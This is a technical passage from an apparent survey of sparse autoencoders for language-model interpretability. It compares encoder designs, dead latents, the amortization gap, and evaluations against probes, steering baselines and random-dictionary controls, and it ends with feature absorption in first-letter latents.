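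JumpReLU needs only one reading per latent. If the reading exceeds a learned threshold θ, the latent takes the reading's full value, and otherwise it is zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents. In the one-atom case, leaving the latent off adds *a*² to the loss in squared error, while switching it on at the correct value adds a penalty of λ. The latent should therefore be on when *a* is greater than √λ, and its best value is then exactly *a*. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5, and a true value of 2 stays at 2.

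The count of active latents also has no slope that training can use, so JumpReLU autoencoders use an approximate derivative that depends only on readings very close to the threshold. The width of this range around the threshold is another setting, which He and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues both set to 0.001. McDougall and colleagues also replaced the count with a penalty on the squared distance from a target number of active latents. They could eliminate all latents that were active on more than 10 percent of tokens by adding a penalty on latents that are active too often.

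TopK autoencoders keep the *K* largest readings for each vector and set the rest to zero. This lets the researcher choose the sparsity directly, without a penalty that would also shrink the remaining latents. The *Qwen-Scope* autoencoders use a *K* of 50 or 100. The drawback is that a simple token gets as many active latents as a complicated one.

BatchTopK keeps the *K* × *B* largest readings across a batch of *B* vectors, so it fixes only the average number kept per vector. Suppose *K* is 2 and two vectors have readings of 5, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 0.5. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first vector and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 from the first but only 2 from the second. A vector's code therefore depends on which other vectors are in the batch, which is inconvenient after training. McDougall and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to choose a threshold for each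 latent that reproduces its behavior during training, then run the model as a JumpReLU autoencoder.

| Design | When a latent is on | Value when on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Its reading is positive | The reading, which the penalty pushes down | Shrinkage |
| Gated | Its gate reading is positive | A second reading | Extra parameters and an extra loss term |
| JumpReLU | Its reading exceeds a learned threshold | The full reading | Approximate derivative for the threshold |
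| TopK | Its reading is among the *K* largest for the vector | The full reading | Same number of latents for every vector |
| BatchTopK | Its reading is among the *K* × *B* largest in the batch | The full reading | Codes depend on the batch during training |

Matryoshka autoencoders change the loss and can use any of these rules. They divide the dictionary into nested parts, such as the first eighth, the first quarter, the first half and the whole. Each part must rebuild the activation vector on its own, and the loss adds up the errors. This encourages the autoencoder to represent broad, common properties with the first latents, which narrower latents then can't replace. McDougall and colleagues found that earlier latents in their Matryoshka-trained autoencoders were active more often, though not in strict order.

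Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared these designs in *SynthSAEBench* on synthetic vectors with known features, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Each vector had 768 dimensions and combined about 34 features from a set of 16,384, many of them correlated or nested. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they expect an autoencoder trained on a language model also to have fewer latents than the model has features. They tested how well each latent detected the feature whose direction was closest to the latent's atom.

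The Matryoshka version did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88, although it reconstructed the vectors poorly. (F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects, and 1 is perfect.) JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost identically. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the vectors contained enough information for better detection. The older L1 design was worse in some respects, but its atoms matched the true directions best when feature strengths varied more.

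### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating on any input. If a latent's reading is negative for every vector, the ReLU always outputs zero, and a small change in the latent's encoder row or offset doesn't affect the loss. The derivative is therefore zero, so training changes neither. The latent's atom doesn't change either, because the decoder always multiplies it by zero. The same thing happens to a latent in a TopK autoencoder if its reading is never among the *K* largest.

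Large dictionaries are especially prone to dead latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million latents, 35 percent in their dictionary of 4 million, and 65 percent in their dictionary of 34 million. The largest dictionary was therefore about eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many working latents, 12 million compared with 2.7 million.

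One remedy is to restart dead latents during training. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, gave them new random directions every 15,000 steps, but 11 percent were still dead at the end of a run on GPT-2. Gao and colleagues (2024) used an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. This gives the dead latents a derivative again and directs them to parts of the vector that the dictionary doesn't yet cover. The Qwen Team added this loss with a weight of 1/32 and reports that almost all of its autoencoders ended up with a negligible number of dead latents.

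Dead latents are harder to prevent in Matryoshka training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that their Matryoshka autoencoders scored poorly when few latents were active per input, and they attribute this to dead latents. Adding a separate auxiliary loss for each nested part reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

### The amortization gap

Even with no dead latents and no shrinkage, the encoder may give the wrong code. The encoder from the example gives the right code for (3, 4), but for (1, 0) its readings are 1, −1.5 and 0.6, so the code is (1, 0, 0.6) instead of (1, 0, 0). The decoder then returns (1.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0).

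Different weights would not solve this. The third latent should be on for the third atom and off for the other two. But the third atom is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so its reading is the same combination of their readings. That reading can't be positive if neither of theirs is. An offset can fix this for vectors of one length, but not for a range of lengths. TopK with *K* = 1 solves it if the encoder's rows are the atoms themselves, because each atom then has its largest reading on its own latent.

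TopK also fails when any two atoms can be active together in varying strengths. For a latent to have the right value, its reading must match the strength of its own atom and not depend on the strength of the other, so its row in the encoder must be perpendicular to every atom except its own. This is possible for all the latents only if no atom is a combination of the others, which requires that there be no more atoms than dimensions. For a basis, the right encoder is the inverse of the matrix of directions. An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, so no encoder with a single linear layer can give the right code for every vector.

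The difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code is called the amortization gap. O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions, at least two features can be active at once, and the restricted isometry property holds. The correct code is recoverable in principle under these conditions, so the gap comes from the encoder. The theorem rules out an encoder that is right for every possible combination of features, but it doesn't establish how large the errors are on typical inputs.

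To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated vectors in 8 dimensions from 16 features, with three active at a time. They compared four ways of computing the code:

- a standard sparse autoencoder;
- an autoencoder whose encoder has additional layers;
- classical sparse coding, which improves each code over many steps;
- a trained autoencoder's dictionary with a fresh optimization of the code for each vector.

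The experimenters scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones. When they supplied the true dictionary, the deeper encoder's correlation was nearly 10 percent higher than the standard one's, and optimizing each code separately did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding's correlation was more than 10 percent higher than any other method's. Both sparse coding and the deeper encoder learned dictionaries about 10 percent closer to the true one than the standard autoencoder's. The gap was wider in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

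These features were independent, and every vector had the same number of active ones, which is unlikely to be true of language. O'Neill and colleagues also tested the methods on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 16,896 atoms for a 768-dimensional layer. The deeper encoder had a slightly lower error than the standard one (0.055 compared with 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 compared with 36), and its latents scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability. However, 22 percent of them were dead, twice the share in the standard autoencoder. Sparse coding had the highest error (0.070), but it used only about 19 latents of meaningful size, and O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for this scale. They also did not test JumpReLU or TopK, so the size of the gap for current designs remains unclear.

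### Matching pursuit as an encoder

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit, the iterative greedy method described earlier, as the encoder. This encoder takes its readings with the dictionary's atoms and has no weights of its own, so the autoencoder has about half as many parameters as a standard one. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the final error, working through all the steps at once.

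After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so the next step tends to choose an atom that explains a different part of the vector. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) restates the classical proof that the error never rises from one step to the next. Encoders that select all their latents in one step don't have this guarantee, because they may select two similar atoms for the same part of the vector and include that part twice in the reconstruction.

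Costa and colleagues compared this design with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, matching pursuit rebuilt the images best at every level of sparsity. With ten active atoms per image, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others leveled off. The atoms with the largest coefficients looked like whole digits. Matching pursuit tended to select these first, then add individual pen strokes in later steps.

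The atoms learned with matching pursuit also overlapped more than those of the other designs, but the atoms it chose for any one image overlapped less. The one-step encoders could not do this. When their atoms overlapped more in general, so did the atoms active on the same image. Costa and colleagues conclude that one-step encoders favor dictionaries of nearly perpendicular atoms. This could be a problem if a network stores related features along similar directions.

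MNIST is a limited test, however. The images have 784 pixels, so a dictionary of 1,000 atoms is only slightly overcomplete, and there are no known features to compare the atoms with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could make that comparison because they knew the features in their synthetic vectors. Matching pursuit again had the lowest reconstruction error, but it recovered the features poorly. When they reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, its reconstructions got better while its recovery of the features got worse. The other designs got worse on both. Their explanation is that a more flexible encoder can exploit accidental overlaps between features, using whatever atoms happen to fit the remainder.

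The results of O'Neill and colleagues and of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are compatible because their experiments differ. O'Neill and colleagues tested sparse coding on a small problem with independent features, adjusting all the latents together under an L1 penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a greedy method that never revises its earlier choices, using a dictionary a quarter the size of the true one. Better inference seems to help when the dictionary can match the features. When it can't, a lower reconstruction error may only mean that the encoder has found more ways to combine the wrong atoms, so lower error alone is a weak reason to prefer an iterative encoder.

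### What each encoder can detect

The choice of encoder also limits the kinds of features an autoencoder can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) starts from the region of activation space where a given latent is on. For the latent to detect only one concept, this region must contain the vectors that express that concept and exclude all others.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is on wherever a weighted sum exceeds a fixed value, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that such a boundary can divide it from all the others. If three concepts form clusters along a line, the middle one can't be isolated, because any such region that contains it also contains at least one of the outer two. With TopK, a latent's region also depends on the other latents' values. Hindupur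 and colleagues show that this region consists of pyramid-shaped pieces, which suit concepts that differ in direction. TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

They tested the first limitation on clusters of points in a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders each had a latent that detected a separable cluster with a perfect F1 score of 1, but no latent in either scored above 0.5 on a nonseparable cluster. TopK's regions were more flexible but still did not fit the nonseparable cluster well.

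A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, respectively. TopK explained at least 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when *K* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the more complex clusters and explained at least 80 percent of the variance for nearly all of them.

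Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both limitations. It measures the distance from the activation vector to each of a set of learned points and turns these distances into a code whose entries sum to one. Only latents whose points are relatively close to the vector are active, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE had latents that detected both kinds of cluster perfectly. It also had the most specific latents in tests on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on the image model DINOv2. However, the DINOv2 test used only 200 latents, fewer than the model's 768 dimensions.

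All these experiments use mutually exclusive concepts, so each vector belongs to a single cluster. In superposition, a vector is the sum of several features that are active together, and its distance from any one learned point depends on all of them. SpaDE's advantage may therefore not carry over to language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trained SpaDE on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where it explained about 62 percent of the variance, below the 85 percent required of the autoencoders in the paper's main experiments.

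## What dictionaries find, and how they score against simpler methods

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they judge a dictionary by how well it rebuilds the activations, how well people or other models can describe its latents, and what happens to the model's output when they change a latent. In early studies, sparse dictionaries beat neurons, PCA and ICA on most of these measures. Harder comparisons since 2025 have found that plain probes often do better than dictionaries on practical tasks, and that partly random dictionaries can score almost as well as fully trained ones.

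### Reconstruction and its effect on the model

The simplest measure is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the dictionary's squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always predicting the average activation vector. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the dictionary does no better than the average. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 active latents per token on average.

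High explained variance does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that a dictionary with unlimited atoms could fit any vector perfectly. Like PCA, explained variance also favors the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which Braun and colleagues found 593 latents assigned to a single high-variance direction. Changing the activations along that direction at tokens after the first had essentially no effect on the model.

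A more direct test is to replace the model's original vectors with the rebuilt ones and measure how much its loss rises. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose from 25 to 40, an increase of about 0.47 in the loss.

Such increases are hard to compare between models, so many papers report the share of the loss recovered:

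(*L*_zero − *L*_rebuilt) / (*L*_zero − *L*_original)

Here *L*_zero is the loss after the experimenter sets all the activations at that location to zero. If the original loss is 2, zeroing raises it to 12, and the rebuilt vectors raise it to 2.2, the share recovered is 98 percent. Even a poor reconstruction of the residual stream gets a high score, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. Some researchers replace the activations with their average instead of zero, which gives scores that aren't comparable with the zero-based ones.

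Gao and colleagues proposed splicing the autoencoder's reconstruction into the model and estimating how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss on the zero-based measure. Yet the loss with the autoencoder spliced in was only as good as that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Capability can therefore drop substantially even when "loss recovered" is close to 100 percent.

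### Labels, probes and interventions

Many studies use automated labeling to test whether individual latents mean anything, which none of these measures shows. Bills and colleagues introduced the method for neurons in 2023. One language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model uses only the description to predict the latent's value on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In a simpler version, the second model predicts only whether each passage activates the latent, and the score is its accuracy.

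A description of a latent can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description saying it is active on every "stop" gets a high score, because it covers the right cases and the test includes few other uses of "stop". The problem gets worse as latents become more specific. Even an accurate description doesn't show that the model uses the latent.

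Probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept. Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on each latent separately and recorded the lowest loss. However, the researcher has to choose the concepts in advance, and a large dictionary may contain a latent that matches one by chance.

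Interventions test whether a latent affects the model's behavior. Experimenters can set it to zero (ablation), hold it at a high value (steering) or copy in its value from another input (patching). The RAVEL benchmark uses patching to change facts about entities. For example, an experimenter might replace the values of some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. A good score doesn't establish that each edited latent corresponds to a feature, since the latents may produce the effect only as a group.

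Gao and colleagues also measured how narrowly a latent affects the output. They removed a latent and recorded the changes in the model's scores for every possible next token over 16 positions. They then divided the sum of the absolute changes by the square root of the sum of their squares, and squared the result. The result is *n* when *n* changes are equal in size and the rest are zero, so it works as an effective count of affected outputs. By this count, removing a latent from GPT-2 affected 10 to 14 percent of the outputs, compared with 60 percent for removing one coordinate of the residual stream.

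### The 2023 comparison with PCA and ICA

Cunningham and colleagues compared the latents of sparse autoencoders with the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. They trained dictionaries of 1,024 atoms on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, then automatically labeled 150 directions from each method. GPT-4 wrote each description from five passages with high activations. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activations on five other high-activation passages and five random ones.

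The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, listed in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, for an average of 0.31. The latent that scored 0.55 was described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and the one that scored −0.11 had a vague description about actions performed by a subject or object.

In the early layers, the dictionary's latents scored far higher than the alternatives, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were barely better than the other methods. The labeling procedure may partly explain the smaller advantage, because latents in later layers are often easiest to understand from their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. When Cunningham and colleagues scored the descriptions on random passages only, all the scores fell, but the dictionary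 still scored highest, especially in the early layers.

ICA was the strongest alternative, even though it was too slow to run on all the data and had only about 4 million residual-stream vectors to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it did well because it searches for directions along which the data is not normally distributed. They expect interference from many other features to add up to a roughly normal distribution, so a direction that represents a real feature should stand out by departing from one.

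These results favor sparse codes over PCA, but they are weak evidence about whether a layer has more features than dimensions. Dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions had labeling scores similar to those of larger dictionaries, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Most of the advantage may therefore come from sparsity rather than from having more atoms than dimensions. The comparison also does not rule out a better basis, because PCA and ICA, unlike the local interaction basis, do not account for how later layers use the activations.

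A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa" and copied, or "patched", latent values from that run into the original one. Patching dictionary latents brought the predictions equally close to those of the "Vanessa" run with fewer patches and smaller changes to the activations than patching PCA components. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

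### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues studied the 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model, mainly with a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. They relied most on human judgment. One of the team scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if one looks only at its strongest activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant a latent was quite interpretable and 0 meant the scorer could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small (162 latents and neurons) and excluded 460 latents that were never or almost never active.

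One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the latent and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The latents' effects on the output also fit their descriptions. Anthropic's model Claude was given only a description of a latent or neuron and had to identify which tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This is stronger evidence than a description of the inputs alone, because the autoencoder was not trained on the network's output. The dictionary recovered 79 percent of the loss on the zero-based measure.

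Templeton and colleagues found that the approach also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. In automated labeling, 100 random latents scored well above 100 random neurons. The latents were also not copies of neurons. In their dictionary of about 1 million atoms, 82 percent of the sampled latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

Some latents represented fairly abstract properties. One was active on misspelled variables in Python, C and Scheme code, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on spelling mistakes in English. When Templeton and colleagues increased its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model returned the result the code would have given without the bug. They found it harder to measure sensitivity, meaning how reliably a latent is active when its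 concept is present.

Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, and only 7 percent of its latents were dead. Most of their measures improved as they added latents. However, many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning.

### Latents against plain probes

Neurons are a weak baseline for detecting a particular property. The usual tool is a linear probe on the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with these probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included recognizing front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another.

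For each task, they picked the latents whose average value differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, and a small neural network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

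Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding latents to the available methods improves test results when a practitioner chooses the best method for each task on separate validation data. Trying many autoencoders and reporting the best result on the test data could have made latents look better than they are. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose latents in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

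They had expected latents to help more in difficult conditions, where a small set of meaningful inputs should reduce overfitting. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. The practitioner now chose latents in up to 40 tasks, but using them did not improve average performance at any setting. Latents also did worse than plain logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

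The remaining test used eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data, and the latent probes often generalized worse here too. In one task, the probe learned to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and was tested on sentences in another language. One of the eight latents chosen for this task represented mentions of living rooms, but another represented materials in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024, which suggests that the probe generalized poorly partly because it relied on accidental correlations.

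A probe on the raw activations can also use information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Consistent with this, Kantamneni and colleagues got better results with less sparse autoencoders and with more latents per task. Their comparison shows that the latents' readable descriptions give no general advantage in classification, though the latents may still be meaningful.

### Steering

Steering also has strong alternatives, including asking the model for the desired behavior. Templeton and colleagues showed that raising a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. The effect is striking, but they did not compare it with the effect of any competing method.

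Wu and colleagues used *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering and concept detection, to compare dictionaries with prompting, fine-tuning, probes and difference-in-means directions. A difference-in-means direction is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. The benchmark's prompts ask a language model to respond to an instruction either normally or in a way that brings in a given concept. Dictionaries were uncompetitive on both tasks, according to Shi and colleagues' summary of the results.

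In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this comparison underrated dictionaries. They used labeled data both to select latents and to describe them, and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. They also found that latents chosen only for their interpretability often had the effects their labels suggested. This did not seem to require very sparse codes, contrary to an earlier finding.

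The two results are compatible. A dictionary may contain a direction that steers well even if people can't find it by its automatic label. But once someone has labeled examples of a concept, they can also compute a difference-in-means direction without training a dictionary. The reply is therefore better evidence that dictionaries contain useful directions than that they should be used to steer toward a known concept.

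### Dictionaries for random networks

A dictionary might also produce readable latents because text has structure, even if the network has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their model before training a new dictionary. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or a period. The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as code, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for them. However, Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable latents in randomly initialized transformers.

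Board games allow a cleaner test because the true state of the board is known. In a study that Shi and colleagues describe, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on transformers that had learned to predict chess moves from transcripts. They measured coverage, which is how well individual latents classify properties of the board, such as which piece is on a square, and board reconstruction, which is how accurately the most precise latents together recover the board.

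| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries clearly captured something the network had learned, but much less than the probes did. Even in this setting, the reconstruction score can be misleading. In an early layer where probes found little information about the board, dictionaries scored 0.52, mostly because many pieces were still on their starting squares. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01. Shi and colleagues did not find an equivalent control in the benchmarks for language models.

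### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the standard measures can detect good dictionaries at all, because dictionaries had done poorly on practical tasks, including those in *AxBench*. They began with synthetic vectors built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the dictionaries exactly the right size and sparsity.

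When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK matched only 3 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Surprisingly, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in language, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

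Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Alongside the ordinary versions, they trained three restricted ones:

- a frozen decoder, whose atoms stay at their random starting directions;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose atoms can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions;
- a frozen encoder, whose weights stay random while its thresholds and the atoms learn.

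The scores below are for dictionaries with about 160 active latents on average, except that the editing range for the frozen decoder also includes less sparse versions. Explained variance is for JumpReLU, and editing is the RAVEL score for BatchTopK.

| Version | Explained variance | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
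| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

On automated labeling, measured by classification accuracy, the soft-frozen BatchTopK version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. About 30 percent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. When a probe could use only one latent, the frozen decoder matched the fully trained version at 0.70 in one comparison, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. Random guessing would give 0.50.

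The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which can still learn a good deal about the features. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Among 73,728 uniformly random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. An atom that starts there could reach a cosine of about 0.67 by turning as far as the rule allows. With fully random atoms, the scores for reconstruction and editing are clearly lower.

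Single-latent probing and automated labeling are worse measures because they barely distinguish dictionaries that differ greatly in how much they have learned. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing result partly to chance matches, which are likely among tens of thousands of latents.

Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. When probes could combine five latents, the restricted versions fell behind by 3.0 to 7.9 percent. Makelov and colleagues also found that, with only a few edits, a frozen decoder was much worse than trained dictionaries at controlling GPT-2's behavior on the name-completion task. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. They propose that any new design should at least beat the restricted versions.

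### How reliable the benchmarks are

Even without random controls, many differences between dictionaries may be too small to trust. SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares more than 200 dictionaries on eight measures. Its dictionaries beat neurons, principal components and residual-stream coordinates on probing and automated labeling. The Matryoshka design led on five of the eight measures although its reconstruction was mediocre, so which design looks best depends on the measure.

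In a 2026 audit described by Shi and colleagues, Chanin examined six of the benchmark's evaluations. When Chanin rescored the same dictionary with different random seeds, its score typically varied by anywhere from 0.2 percent on some probing measures to 23 percent on one intervention measure. Only 7 of 34 measurement settings could reliably distinguish variants of a dictionary.

One measure also failed a basic validity check. Chanin tested it on an ideal dictionary for synthetic data, with 4,096 true feature directions and exactly the right coefficients, and it ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping this measure, along with another that got worse as training progressed. Running such measures more often would not help, because they reward the wrong things as well as being noisy.

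### Finding features nobody has named

Probes and difference-in-means directions require someone to name a property and collect examples of it, a limitation that these comparisons mostly leave out. A dictionary lists candidate properties without needing labeled examples, so it could help audit a model whose problems nobody has yet identified. A fair test of this use would measure how often dictionaries lead researchers to something important that they would otherwise have missed.

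Kantamneni and colleagues cite two encouraging cases. Marks and colleagues used latents to find and remove bias in a classifier, and Smith and Brinkmann used them to identify undesirable features in a model of human preferences. In another case, removing latents was more effective than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labeled data was scarce. Each study covers a single example, and the competing methods vary in strength.

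Kantamneni and colleagues tried to confirm some of these exploratory benefits. Latents helped them find mislabeled data and accidental correlations in their datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results. The researchers do not rule out that dictionaries are useful for other tasks.

Anthropic's researchers have also used learned latents to trace how a model reaches an answer. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs of how latents influence one another and the output. The latents came from transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. The researchers judged that the graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

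Finding a worrying latent is only the first step in an audit. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, flattery, power-seeking and dangerous knowledge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and changing some of them changed the model's behavior accordingly. They warn against reading too much into the existence of such latents, since a model can represent lying, or be able to lie, without lying.

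## Splitting and absorption as products of the objective

Many of the extra latents in a larger dictionary are narrower versions of latents in a smaller one, a pattern known as feature splitting. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents divided the same text between them, one for digits, one for letters and one for ASCII characters encoded in base64. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented new concepts.

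The sparsity penalty alone can produce splitting even when the network has a single representation of base64, so splitting does not prove that the network lacks one.

### Gaps in first-letter latents

Absorption, in which a broad latent stays off where a narrower one is active, is harder to notice than splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with a spelling task with known answers. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word and recorded the residual stream at that word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the latent most similar to each probe in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

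Most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched the probe, but no dictionary's latents classified words as well as the probes did. Latents in very sparse dictionaries were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in less sparse dictionaries missed fewer words but were wrong more often when active.

Some of the misses were harmless. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with lowercase and uppercase L, which together covered the letter. Using both instead of one raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

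The word "short" was a more serious case. In one layer 3 dictionary, a latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A latent for variants of "short" activated instead. Its atom had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

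Chanin and colleagues then removed this latent, which lowered the model's score for S relative to the other letters by more than 6. Removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they took the S direction out of the latent's atom before removing the latent, the removal no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using S information that came from the latent for "short".

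To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all the main latents were off. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its atom pointed partly along the probe. This count is conservative because it leaves out cases where the main latent is only weakened or several narrow latents replace it. They still found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with both dictionary size and sparsity.

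The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token. *SAEBench* instead measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. This works at every layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the contribution.

### The cost of separate latents

A small calculation shows why absorption lowers the loss. Suppose the directions of a parent feature ("starts with S") and a child feature ("the word *short*") are perpendicular unit vectors *p* and *c*. Each feature has strength 1 when it is on, and the parent is always on when the child is. An input with the child then has the activation vector *p* + *c*.

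If each feature has its own latent, both latents have the value 1 on this input, so the L1 norm is 2. A single latent with the atom (*p* + *c*)/√2 and the value √2, about 1.41, can rebuild the same vector exactly. The parent latent can then stay off on child inputs.

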